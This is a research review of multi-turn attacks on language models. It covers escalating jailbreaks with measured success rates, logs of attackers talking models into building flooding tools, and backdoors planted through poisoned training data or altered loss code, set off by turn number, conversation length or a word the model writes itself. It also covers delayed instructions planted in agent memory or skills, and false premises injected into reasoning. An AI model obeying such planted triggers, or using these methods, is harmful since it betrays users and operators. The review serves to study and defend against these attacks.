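In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) scripted 1,500 five-turn conversations that led up to a harmful request and tested them on seven models. They then sent only the final message of each. The table shows the success rates.

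| Model | Illegal activities, with history | Illegal activities, final message only | Offensive content, with history | Offensive content, final message only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.5% | 0.7% | 97.4% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 28.9% | 84.6% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 27.4% | 66.0% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 14.4% | 11.8% | 80.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.1% | 11.6% | 68.2% | 78.8% |
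| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the two kinds of request, the attack succeeded 65.45% of the time against GPT-4o mini and 0.10% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The conversation history made a large difference for some combinations of model and request type and almost none for others. For GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, it reduced success on offensive content. All seven models take their own earlier replies as input in the same way, so a history of compliant replies can't be enough on its own to make an attack work.

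The tests show Gemini's near-immunity only against scripts fixed in advance, which could not adapt to the model's replies as Crescendo's messages do. The scripts also ended with an explicit request, which Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku almost always refused even on its own. Those two models may simply have recognised the final message as one to refuse, as LLaMA-2 did when the user named the swear word. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, came from the same family as the most resistant model, but it agreed with human labels 98% of the time, so bias is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

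Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with a different set of 6,986 multi-turn attacks in *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report. Against Gemini 3 Pro, a later Google model, 73.35% of the multi-turn attacks succeeded, compared with 18.10% of single-turn prompts. Across all 15 models, the multi-turn success rate ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on, Grok's rate was 43.47%. Cisco had found a similar spread among models with downloadable weights, from 25.86% to 92.78%, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*.

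Conley and Chang used different material for the single-turn and multi-turn tests, so the difference between the two rates reflects how hard each set was as well as any effect of extra turns. For all three Amazon models, the multi-turn rate was 26 to 35 percentage points lower than the single-turn rate. Those models may have happened to handle the single-turn prompts badly, which would explain the result better than the idea that conversation always weakens a model's defences.

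Of the five strategies in Cisco's attacks, Crescendo had the lowest success rate, at 20.04%, and role-play the highest, at 29.89%. Within each strategy, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy. This pattern could arise because all the strategies exploit one weakness that some developers had reduced more than others, or because models differ in how readily they refuse harmful requests of any kind.

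### What attackers and testers have achieved

Deployed chatbots have extra filters that tests of the underlying models often leave out. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) says the researchers obtained information about biological weapons by gradually steering the conversations. The article's headline gives a success rate of 88%. This matches the figure for Grok 4.1 Fast in Cisco's May report, which covered many kinds of harm, so the 88% probably isn't specific to biological weapons.

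The attackers in the Talos logs mostly used simpler methods. Many claimed to own the equipment they were targeting, or described the work as a hacking contest or a search for bugs that companies pay to learn about. In one case a model objected that a bulk-mailing plan was "phishing-adjacent", then reversed its judgement when the user claimed, without proof, that the recipients were former users of his site. The exchange took several turns, but the user could have made the same claim in the first message.

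Another user said he was testing his own home network's defences against attacks that flood a server with traffic. After some questions, the model built the tools. Later messages mentioned Android televisions, and he seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. The model began to object and kept objecting. In this case the growing history made the model more suspicious, but it had already delivered the basic software.

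In other logs, models responded with requests for proof of permission before doing anything, and one attacker gave up on a model that resisted and switched to an uncensored one. Talos gives no success rates. Its logs come only from people who left them where researchers could find them, and more careful attackers may work differently.

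## How can a backdoor trigger be spread across a conversation?

Unlike a user who escalates or splits a task, a backdoor attacker first interferes with the model's training to plant a behaviour. Anyone who later meets the trigger condition sets off that behaviour, even without knowing about it. In a chat model, the condition can depend on the whole conversation, not just the latest message.

### How altered training teaches a condition

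Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how far its outputs are from those in the training examples. It treats a planted example like any other. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard case with two sets of examples, D(clean) for the ordinary ones and D(poison) for the attacker's. Each example pairs an input x with a desired output y, and L is the loss.

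θ* = the weights θ that minimise the sum of L( M_θ(x), y ) over all (x, y) in D(clean) ∪ D(poison)

Suppose a company trains a model to keep passwords secret, and an attacker adds conversations to the training data in which the user mentions a castle and the assistant reveals the password. Training penalises the model for revealing a password in the clean examples and for withholding it in the planted ones, so the model best fits both sets by revealing the password only when a castle is mentioned. The clean examples help the attacker because they make the model look normal otherwise.

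The model learns a general rule rather than just memorizing the training examples. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, a model was trained to recite its system prompt whenever the user's message reached 64 tokens. It then recited system prompts that were not in its training data, and could usually recite even random strings of characters. The threshold was not exact, as the model revealed the prompt 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67.

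The intended rule can be written as a function g that equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the notation for conversations, where H(t−1) is the history and q(t) the new message, the attacker wants

r(t) ~ M(planted) if g( H(t−1), q(t) ) = 1

r(t) ~ M(clean) if g( H(t−1), q(t) ) = 0

with M(clean) standing for the model's ordinary behaviour.

If the model sees only one message, g can depend only on that message. Yang, Hao and Lin (2025), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, describe the input at turn t of a conversation as an element of a product of spaces,

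X(1) × Y(1) × X(2) × Y(2) × … × X(t)

where X(i) contains the possible user messages at turn i and Y(i) the possible replies. Each factor can hold part of the condition. Two topics that appear in different messages of a six-message conversation can be arranged in 6 × 5 = 30 ways, for example, and the attacker can make the backdoor respond to all of them or only one. A conversation also has properties that a lone message lacks, such as the number of turns so far and the words of the model's earlier replies. All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, so the attacker needs no new kind of training to exploit it.

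### Triggers that must all appear

Two groups developed distributed triggers in 2024. Yang and colleagues' work first appeared that year as a preprint by Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), and the other group was Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), with *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*. For two triggers A and B, the rule is

g = 1 if A is in q(i) and B is in q(j), for two different turns i and j up to the present

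Tong and colleagues took the idea from secret sharing, a method in cryptography that divides a secret into n pieces so that any k of them reveal it and k − 1 reveal nothing. They planted a backdoor that made the model refuse a harmless request, the reverse of a jailbreak. To prevent a single trigger from activating it, they also trained on conversations that paired only one trigger with the normal reply. They fine-tuned two open models, and the table shows how often each gave the planted refusal when the triggers were two rare strings of letters.

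| Model and share of conversations with both triggers | Both triggers present | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 5% | 99.1% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, 5% | 75.0% | 38.3% | 37.8% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, 20% | 99.7% | 16.7% | 8.2% | 3.9% |

The top row shows the paper's headline result, over 99% success after altering 5% of the data. At the same percentage, Llama 3 refused more than a third of harmless requests with no trigger, and a single trigger hardly changed that. It had learned to refuse too often, and even more often when both triggers were present, which is quite different from the intended rule. A user would also quickly notice how often the model refused.

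Tong and colleagues' own tests on Mistral only partly support their conclusion that the position of the triggers doesn't matter. At the 5% level, the attack succeeded 70% to 98% of the time when the order of the triggers was swapped, depending on the kind of trigger, and 54% to 76% of the time when the second trigger came one turn later. In another test, the first trigger appeared in both messages and the second was left out. This almost never worked (0.2%) when the triggers were two names placed before the user's messages, but it worked 76% of the time when they were meaningless strings optimised by a program. With those strings, the model seems to have learned to respond to something like "two odd strings" rather than the specific pair.

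Yang and colleagues used topics as triggers instead of fixed words, which makes the messages look natural. In one version, the user asks about banks and later asks a harmful question about robbery. The rule is

g = 1 if topic B is in q(t) and topic A is in q(j), for some earlier turn j

The attacker wants the model to answer the first question normally and the second harmfully. In another version, both topics are harmful, and the attacker wants the model to refuse the first question and then answer the second. Across three models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded in 76% to 94% of test conversations. The same models trained only on the clean data gave the harmful answer in 3% to 18% of those conversations, so most of the effect came from the planted examples, not the conversation itself. When only one of the trigger topics came up, the backdoored models still refused harmful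 questions 88% to 96% of the time.

### The turn number as trigger

A user has to mention something to set off a distributed trigger, even if only by accident. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, removed this requirement. They first posted the work in January 2026, and in the main test of the latest version the rule is simply

g = 1 if t ≥ 9

The model answers normally for eight turns and then replies with a fixed sentence, whatever the user writes.

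In this design, the attacker tampers with the code that computes the loss and leaves the stored training data unchanged. During training, the altered code replaces the correct reply with the planted one at the chosen turns. A company that borrows training code from elsewhere would therefore miss the attack even if it checked its data carefully.

Lu and colleagues tested four open models from different families on conversations of 2 to 15 turns, most of which they had to build by joining shorter ones. On average, the planted sentence appeared at 98.10% of the target turns and was absent from 99.96% of the other turns. On two conversation datasets not used in training, the average success rate was 91.73%.

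The backdoored models kept an average of 97.78% of their original utility across two tests, with 100.89% on multiple-choice knowledge and 94.67% on conversational quality. The second result matters more for a chat model, so the damage to ordinary use is small but perhaps not negligible.

The input doesn't include the turn number, so the model must infer it from the markers that separate messages and show who is speaking. It might instead respond to the amount of text, since later turns usually have more text before them. Lu and colleagues tested this possibility on one of the models by varying the length of the earlier turns.

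| Turn | Average length of the input in tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,842 | Planted reply in 96.9% of cases |
| 9 | 2,975 | Planted reply in 98.6% |
| 9 | 3,885 | Planted reply in 97.0% |
| 8 | 3,842 | No planted reply in 99.8% |

Length made almost no difference. When the researchers put the same messages, in the same order, into a format the models had not been trained on, the average success rate across the four models fell to 4.6%. The models evidently relied on the familiar format to count turns.

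An attacker can also use the conversation's length as the trigger, so nobody has to type anything unusual. Wen and colleagues trained a model so that, once a conversation grew long enough, it would produce a command to e-mail the conversation to the attacker. When simulated users chatted with it normally, the model produced the command with the right content in 1% of trials below 500 tokens, 37% between 500 and 700, and 75% above 700. The last figure comes from only 32 trials, and the check covered only the first 30 tokens of the copied conversation.

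Wen and colleagues trained a model to give one fixed topic label to news articles of 90 tokens or more. To find out what activated this backdoor, they gave the model articles of 30 to 60 tokens and altered only the position numbers that mark each token's place. When they added the same amount to every position, the model still gave the label to 24.2% of the articles, the rate expected for ordinary articles. Doubling the distances between tokens raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. The trigger was therefore the apparent distance between tokens, not the actual amount of text.

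These backdoors suggest that an attack can need its history without gradually changing the model's attitude to a request. If a backdoor first acts at turn nine, the content of the first eight messages makes no difference, but Wei, Lee and Erichson's effective horizon would still be all nine messages, because deleting any of them makes the ninth turn the eighth.

### A trigger that the model writes itself

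Yang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could put triggers only in the user's messages, because the model writes the replies. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, a study from October 2026, put the trigger in the replies. For a trigger word w, the rule is

g = 1 if w is in an earlier reply r(j) and q(t) is a harmful request

The trigger word in the main experiments was "dormant". A user might ask what to call a volcano that has been quiet for centuries, and the model's answer would naturally contain the word. If the next message is a harmful request, the model complies, even though no user message contains the trigger.

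To teach this rule, the researchers trained the models on matched pairs of conversations that contained the same harmful request. The assistant complied in the conversation where its earlier reply contained the word and refused in the one where it didn't. Because the request was the same in both, the model had to use its own earlier reply to determine whether to comply.

Across four models and three levels of poisoning, the attack succeeded in 84% to 100% of the test conversations where the word had appeared. But the word appeared in only 22% to 65% of the conversations, so the overall success rate was about 22% to 64%. Zhang, Guan and colleagues chose opening questions that often failed to make the word appear, because they also wanted to test what happened when it didn't. They report that better questions make it appear nearly every time, so with those questions the overall success rate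 would be close to 84% to 100%.

The models refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests when the opening question failed to bring out the word, and 96% to 100% after an ordinary first turn. The backdoor was therefore fairly specific to the word, at least over two turns. The researchers did not test whether the word still works after several unrelated turns.

They also examined the direction in one model's internal states that tracks its tendency to refuse. They compared 100 pairs of conversations that differed by one word in the earlier reply, such as "serene" in place of "dormant". The trigger lowered the refusal signal at the last layer in 95 of the pairs, and the average fell from 71.0 to 67.9. The shift was consistent but not large relative to the total, and measuring it does not show that it caused the model to comply. Running the same comparison on a model without the backdoor would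 help show how much of the shift comes from the planted rule and how much from the words themselves.

Of all these designs, this one looks most like gradual escalation, because in both a harmless opening leads the model to write something that affects how it treats the next request. In Russinovich and colleagues' swear-word example, success also seemed to depend on a word in the model's own replies. But the user wanted the swear word, so the earlier replies were relevant to the final request. "Dormant" is unrelated to the harmful request and matters only because training linked the two. Both attacks are possible because the model takes its own words as input, but that doesn't explain why those particular words have an effect.

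### Attackers, accomplices and innocent users

In an ordinary jailbreak, the person writing the messages wants the forbidden result. Wen and colleagues point out that with a backdoor, this person may be working with the attacker or may be a victim. Which is more likely depends on the trigger condition and on what the attacker planted.

| Condition | Planted behaviour in the tests | Who could set it off |
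|---|---|---|
| Two strings or names in different messages | Refusing a harmless request | An accomplice, or anyone who happens to use both |
| Two topics in different messages | Answering a harmful question | Someone who asks a harmful question after raising the other topic |
| Turn nine or later | A fixed sentence, or a much shorter answer | Anyone who keeps talking |
| A long conversation | A command to e-mail the conversation to the attacker | Anyone who keeps talking |
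| A certain word in an earlier reply | Answering a harmful question | Someone who asks a harmful question after the word has appeared |

The danger to innocent users is clearest when the trigger is a turn number or conversation length, because a normal conversation can reach it without anyone intending to. The planted behaviour can also be hard to notice. In another of Lu and colleagues' tests, the backdoored models gave relevant but one-sentence answers from turn nine on. On a ten-point scale, an automated judge scored these 1.9 to 3.3 points lower than the clean models' answers. A user might think that the model just handles long conversations badly.

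The word in the model's reply poses much less danger of this kind. "Dormant" occurs in fewer than 0.2% of exchanges in the three conversation datasets that Zhang, Guan and colleagues checked, and it does nothing unless a harmful request follows. The researchers use the phrase "clean user input" for this attack, but the input is clean only in that it lacks the trigger, since the second message still openly asks for something forbidden.

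A high success rate for a backdoor shows that training can create a weakness, whereas a high success rate for Crescendo reveals one the model already had. The backdoor experiments therefore reveal little about how often unaltered models have such weaknesses. They do show that models can base their behaviour on the turn number, a combination of distant topics or a single word in their own replies. An ordinary attack could in principle exploit the same information, but these experiments don't show whether any does.

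### Conditions set during the conversation

A user can create something like a backdoor without changing the model. In the password story, the user could write in the first message that "lighthouse" will from now on mean "fill in the blank", and then send only that word at turn four. Most models follow harmless delayed instructions like this.

An outsider can also set up the trigger. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied agents that read a document containing an instruction to act later, when the user says something such as "thanks". They call this an "inference-time backdoor", meaning a backdoor set up while the model is in use. They tested 896 pairs of instructions. The two instructions in each pair shared a harmful goal and a surrounding document, but one applied immediately and the other took effect only after the user's next message. Averaged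 over seven models, the agents carried out the delayed instruction in 16.5% of cases and the immediate one in 2.4%.

Rates varied widely between models. xAI's Grok 4.20 never carried out the immediate instructions but carried out 34.2% of the delayed ones, while two Qwen models carried out 2.1% of the delayed ones and often described the text as a phishing attempt. No model carried out the immediate instructions at the second turn, so the extra turn alone does not explain why the delayed ones worked.

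Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, give a general definition of such attacks on agents. Let h(t) be everything that happens while the agent handles the request at turn t, and let s(t) be what it has stored from earlier requests. U(t) equals 1 if the attacker's goal is achieved at turn t, and f is the rule by which the agent updates what it stores. The attack then has the form

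s(t+1) = f( s(t), h(t) ), with U(t) = 0 and U(t+k) = 1 for some later turn t+k

The harmful text enters at turn t and is stored, but causes no harm until k turns later. It can be stored in the conversation history, in a memory that the agent consults in later conversations, or in a *skill*, a reusable set of instructions for a kind of task. Each of the three attack strategies succeeded more than 50% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, one of the seven models tested. Skills were the most vulnerable kind of storage overall.

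The analogy with a backdoor holds for the timing. In both cases the behaviour is delayed until a condition is met, the turn that sets it off can look harmless, and testing the model before then does not reveal the behaviour. Someone who saw only the conversation from the trigger onwards could not tell the two apart.

Giving the full conversation to an unaltered copy of the model could show whether the rule is in the weights or in the conversation. If it is in the weights, the copy should behave normally, as Yang and colleagues' clean models mostly did. If it is in the conversation, the copy can follow it just as the original did. A model can recognise an instruction in a document as suspicious and ignore it, as the Qwen models often did, but it can't reject a planted rule this way because the rule doesn't appear in the input.

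A backdoor is also present in every conversation and every copy of the model, and it can survive further training. After Yang and colleagues trained their backdoored models on 20,000 more clean conversations, the attack still succeeded 60% to 72% of the time. On the smallest model, the success rate of a backdoor with one trigger topic fell from 78% to 10%, while that of a backdoor with two fell only from 76% to 65%. The researchers attribute the difference to ordinary data, which rarely contains both topics together and so rarely contradicts the planted rule. The length trigger that made a model recite its system prompt still worked about 40% of the time after the model was trained to classify news. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor, so a routine test would not have raised suspicion.

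A condition set in a conversation lasts only while the model can read it. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested just two turns, and note that a longer session might stop the instruction from working if the software drops or summarises old text. The user can remove the condition immediately by starting a new conversation, unless the agent has copied it into a memory or a skill, in which case somebody has to find the entry and delete it. A saved condition is closer to a real backdoor, but it is still text that a person can read, and deleting it leaves the model as it was before. Removing a real backdoor requires control of the weights, which most users and many companies that build on other firms' models don't have. Those who do can retrain or replace the model, but first they need a reason to suspect it.

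## What happens when an intermediate step is corrupted?

An attacker can hide a falsehood, such as a wrong total or an invented search result, instead of an instruction in a conversation or an agent's memory. The model then uses the falsehood in later work, though the attacker has not changed the final request.

An attacker who corrupts an intermediate step often wants a wrong answer rather than a forbidden one. A model has no reason to refuse to add up an invoice, so safety training may play no part, and measuring the model's tendency to refuse might show nothing unusual.

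A falsehood can enter in four places. In an earlier turn, a user can state a false premise that the model accepts. Someone who controls the stored conversation can insert a reply that the model never wrote. Someone who runs the model can alter the reasoning that many recent models write before they answer. An outsider can supply a false tool result, or a false note that an agent stores and consults later.

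### How one wrong step reaches the answer

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task that is simple enough to follow by hand. The model receives a list that assigns a number to each of many common words. Every turn names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. If d(t) is the number for turn t and S(t) is the total after it, then

S(t) = S(t−1) + d(t), with S(0) = 0

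Suppose the first five numbers are 12, 7, −4, 9 and 20, and somebody changes the model's second reply from 19 to 29.

| Turn | Number to add | Correct total | Total if the model builds on the altered reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 19 | 29 (altered) |
| 3 | −4 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 | 9 | 24 | 34 |
| 5 | 20 | 44 | 54 |

Every addition after turn 2 is correct, but the final answer is 10 too high. The attack doesn't change the last request, and the model carries it out correctly on the total it has.

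A model that added all five numbers in the list again would get 44. It can recover by recomputing the altered step, but it fails if it treats that step as settled. To recompute the step, the model needs the original material and the ability to do the step correctly. If a tool had supplied the 29 and the list were not in the conversation, the model could not check the number.

### False premises, invented replies and false documents

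Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, presented the same falsehoods to three small models in five ways. They used ten established facts, such as 1 + 1 = 2. Each conversation had four truthful turns, then the falsehood, then ten more turns. The table shows how many replies from the fifth turn on affirmed the falsehood or built on it.

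| How the falsehood was presented | Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| As the model's own earlier reply | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| As an argument from the user | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| As a paper cited by the user | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| As a retrieved document | 68.2% | 15.8% |
| With an order to treat it as true | 94.0% | 84.2% |

The third model, GPT-5.4 Mini, never accepted a falsehood in 500 conversations. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim in the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) that most models keep building on a false premise once it enters the conversation.

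An invented reply had almost no effect, but these models had learned the facts in training and could compare the reply with what they knew. The result therefore doesn't rule out the idea that models trust their own words. A running total exists only in the conversation, so the model can check it only by doing the sum again. Knowledge also seems to help models resist repeated pressure from a user. In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), models that began with a right answer changed it about 10% of the time, while those that began with a wrong one changed it up to 50% of the time by the fourth turn.

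The other rows need some caution. The retrieved document came with a label styled as a system message, so Gemini's 68.2% may reflect the format as well as trust in documents. Gemini's 23.5% for a cited paper fell to zero in a small repeat that used only two of the facts and more random sampling. The last row measures obedience at least as much as error, because a model can follow an order to treat something as true without being misled.

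Giovanny and colleagues report that GLM recovered in 94.5% of the conversations where it had accepted a falsehood, and Gemini in 73.9%. But they count a conversation as recovered if at least one later reply was free of the falsehood. In more than 80% of these conversations the model later returned to the falsehood, so "wavered" would be a better description than "recovered".

Even a strong model's knowledge doesn't always protect it from a false premise. When the related model GPT-5.4 received a short history containing the false sum and an instruction to reply with only the answer, the probability of "2" fell from nearly 100% to about 44%, and the model answered "1". The instruction prevented it from questioning the premise before answering.

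Inserting a reply requires control of the conversation history, which is sometimes easy to get. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) found eight chatbot plugins, used on 8,000 websites, that accept the history from the visitor's browser without checking that it is genuine. A check would stop invented replies, but Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, point out that an untampered history can still contain falsehoods. They also describe attacks that divide a false premise among several pieces of text, each harmless alone. This resembles task splitting, except that the model combines the pieces instead of the attacker.

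When an assistant stores notes, an attack can also affect other people's conversations. *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (2023) describes an attacker who briefly chats with someone else's assistant and plants misinformation in its memory. When the owner later asks an innocent question about the topic, the assistant presents the misinformation as fact.

### Altered reasoning

Researchers who run a model themselves can edit its reasoning and let it continue from the edited text. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted one arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four open models on school mathematics problems. In one case, the error led the model to conclude in its reasoning that the answer was $20, but it then gave the correct final answer, $18, without mentioning a mistake.

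The three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave a correct answer without openly correcting the error in their reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error in 42.7% of cases and gave a correct answer without doing so in 20.1%.

Phan and colleagues considered whether the models ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again when writing the answer. The effect persisted when they hid the question, which they take as evidence of a hidden ability to detect errors. The models could not have started again from the hidden question, but they could still have redone the sum from the numbers in the reasoning. This distinction hardly matters for recovery, because either way the models did not treat the step as settled.

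Models are much worse at recovering from their own mistakes than from planted ones. The paper reports a recovery rate of 1.9% for one R1 model, but this is a share of all its attempts, most of which contained no mistake. When their reasoning went wrong without interference on the same set of problems, the three R1 models still answered correctly about 7% to 11% of the time. The most likely reason for the difference is that a planted mistake usually affects a step the model can do correctly, whereas its own mistakes tend to occur at steps where it would make the same mistake again. Experiments with planted mistakes therefore probably overstate how well models recover in ordinary use.

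von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of change to the reasoning of nine open models, including wrong steps, invented mathematical facts and irrelevant text. They sampled eight continuations after each change and asked whether at least five reached the right answer. In most settings the models recovered almost every time. The smallest model did worst, and early changes did more damage than late ones.

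The models often expressed doubt just after the altered text, with phrases like "Wait, no, that's not quite right", before returning to the problem. A paraphrase that kept the content correct lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. It removed most of the expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Expressing doubt therefore seems to prompt the recomputation that recovery depends on, although the paraphrase also changed the style in other ways.

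Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They began a model's reasoning with a passage that was empty, wrong, or about another question. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original level. Large models could identify irrelevant passages almost perfectly when asked, yet often followed the same passages when they appeared in their own reasoning. The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures after short irrelevant openings. In 29 of them, the model reconsidered at least once, but it only checked details within the irrelevant argument and did not notice that it was solving the wrong problem.

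The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies corrupted different amounts of the reasoning. von Recum and colleagues usually altered one step in the model's own reasoning, on problems that every model studied could solve, so much of the correct work was often still there. Yang, Lee and colleagues replaced the opening entirely, and their full-length wrong passages ended with a final answer. Adding a sentence that told the model to think again raised accuracy on these passages by 15 to 34 percentage points, but at best to about half its normal level. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) falls in between. A single wrong first step reduced accuracy by 3.7% to 11.4% in most of the models tested and had no effect on the large Qwen3-235B-A22B.

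An attacker can also corrupt the worked examples that a prompt gives a model to imitate. Von Recum and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zhou and others in which faulty reasoning in such examples increased errors. The model picks up a faulty method from the examples, even though no step of the current problem is wrong at the outset, so recomputing a step by the same method would not help.

### Errors without an attacker

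Models also corrupt their own intermediate steps. If a model got each step right with a constant probability p and never corrected itself, the number of steps n it could complete before its chance of a perfect record fell to one half would be

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At a constant 99% accuracy per step, a model's chance of a perfect record falls to one half after about 69 steps. In the running-total task, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of a perfect record fell below one half within 15 turns, so its accuracy per step must have declined.

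Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier errors were responsible by rewriting the history so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the lower the model's accuracy at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. The models made new mistakes after seeing old ones, which goes beyond the carry-over in the table of totals. Carry-over alone would not lower accuracy in this experiment, because a turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Turns 3 to 5 in the table would all count as correct.

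Very large models without a reasoning mode were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may have protected them. In a related experiment, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that inserted text did far more harm to a counter that the model wrote and read back at every step than to the processing of single steps.

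Models also often lose track in more realistic work. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving mathematics problems. When the user revealed the requirements one at a time, performance was 39% lower on average than when the user gave them all at once. Putting the same pieces into one message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so the wording was not the main problem. The paper's suggested causes include models guessing at missing requirements, answering too early and then relying on their wrong answers.

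Another test in the same study comes close to isolating the effect of the conversation history. At the end of the conversation, the user repeated all the requirements in a single message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 59.1 without the repetition and 90.9 when it received the same list in a new conversation. Because the final message contained all the information, the remaining gap of about 14 points must come from the earlier turns. For GPT-4o mini, the gap was about 18 points.

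Researchers disagree about how much of the loss comes from the model's own replies. *MAIGO* (2026) identifies contamination by these replies as one cause, which further training can reduce. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the loss to the model misunderstanding what the user wants, and notes that the simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption. Rewriting the input to clarify the user's intent recovered much of the lost performance. Both explanations could be right, since a misunderstanding does more damage once the model has written an answer based on it.

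Newer models still have the problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026) reported losses of 14 to 22 percentage points in five models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss in question answering, and letting the models look up documents did not remove it.

Models may use a step that the user has withdrawn. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), users proposed a change to a task and then rejected it. Ten models made 748 errors they had not made on the original task, and 446 of those wrong answers (60%) contained the rejected proposal. The check included comments and explanations, so some of these answers may have mentioned the proposal without using it.

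Reasoning before answering protected models in the running-total task but not when requirements arrived one at a time, where o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as other models. This is probably because a model can recompute the correct total from the list at any time, but has to wait or guess when it doesn't yet know all the requirements. Reasoning models also wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more guesses.

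### How much does the attacker add?

An attacker who changes an intermediate step exploits a weakness the model already has. In the running-total task, the altered 29 does the same damage whether an attacker inserted it or the model made a mistake. But an attacker can choose which step is wrong, how it is wrong and where it seems to come from. Gemini's results suggest that the apparent source can matter a great deal. Gemini accepted the same falsehoods 0.1% of the time when they were presented as its own reply and 68.2% of the time when they were presented as a retrieved document.

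The comparison is different when the attacker wants a forbidden action. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, September 2026) examined whether jailbreak text left in the conversation makes an agent ignore a later safety reminder. Eight open models worked on 192 simulated office tasks. In one, the request asks an agent to compile a report on aircraft defects and to mark a faulty cargo door as "deferred" before an engineer has signed the required page. The system prompt forbids this.

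The researchers paused each agent after it had done some of the legitimate work. They either kept the jailbreak text in the user's message or replaced it with neutral text of the same length. They then resumed the agent from that point twice, once with a neutral reminder to review the task and once with a reminder to check for harm and missing permissions. A case counts as "persistent unsafe" if the agent carried out the forbidden action both times.

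The paper's headline figures for this outcome range from 1.0% for Qwen3.6-27B to 85.7% for Qwen3-14B, but they combine cases with and without the jailbreak text. Separating the two sets of cases, using the counts in the paper's appendix, gives rather different figures.

| Model | Persistent unsafe, jailbreak text kept | Persistent unsafe, jailbreak text replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 310 of 380 (82%) | 341 of 380 (90%) |
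| Qwen3.5-9B | 86 of 380 (23%) | 134 of 380 (35%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65 of 384 (17%) | 23 of 384 (6%) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 54 of 380 (14%) | 68 of 380 (18%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 50 of 380 (13%) | 7 of 380 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 380 (3%) | 12 of 380 (3%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9 of 384 (2%) | 17 of 384 (4%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3 of 384 (1%) | 5 of 384 (1%) |

Keeping the jailbreak text increased persistent unsafe behaviour in only two of the eight models, Gemma-3-12B and Mistral-Small-24B, but the increase was large in both. Qwen3-14B mostly complied with the request with or without a jailbreak, so its high rate is almost entirely due to a general failure to refuse.

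The safety reminder had mixed effects. Across both versions of the text combined, it reduced the number of cases in which Qwen3.5-9B took the forbidden action from 440 to 258 out of 760, but the number for Qwen3-14B rose from 671 to 701. The reminder also disrupted legitimate work. Mistral-Small-24B failed to complete 13.1% of the harmless tasks after the safety reminder but completed those same tasks after the neutral one.

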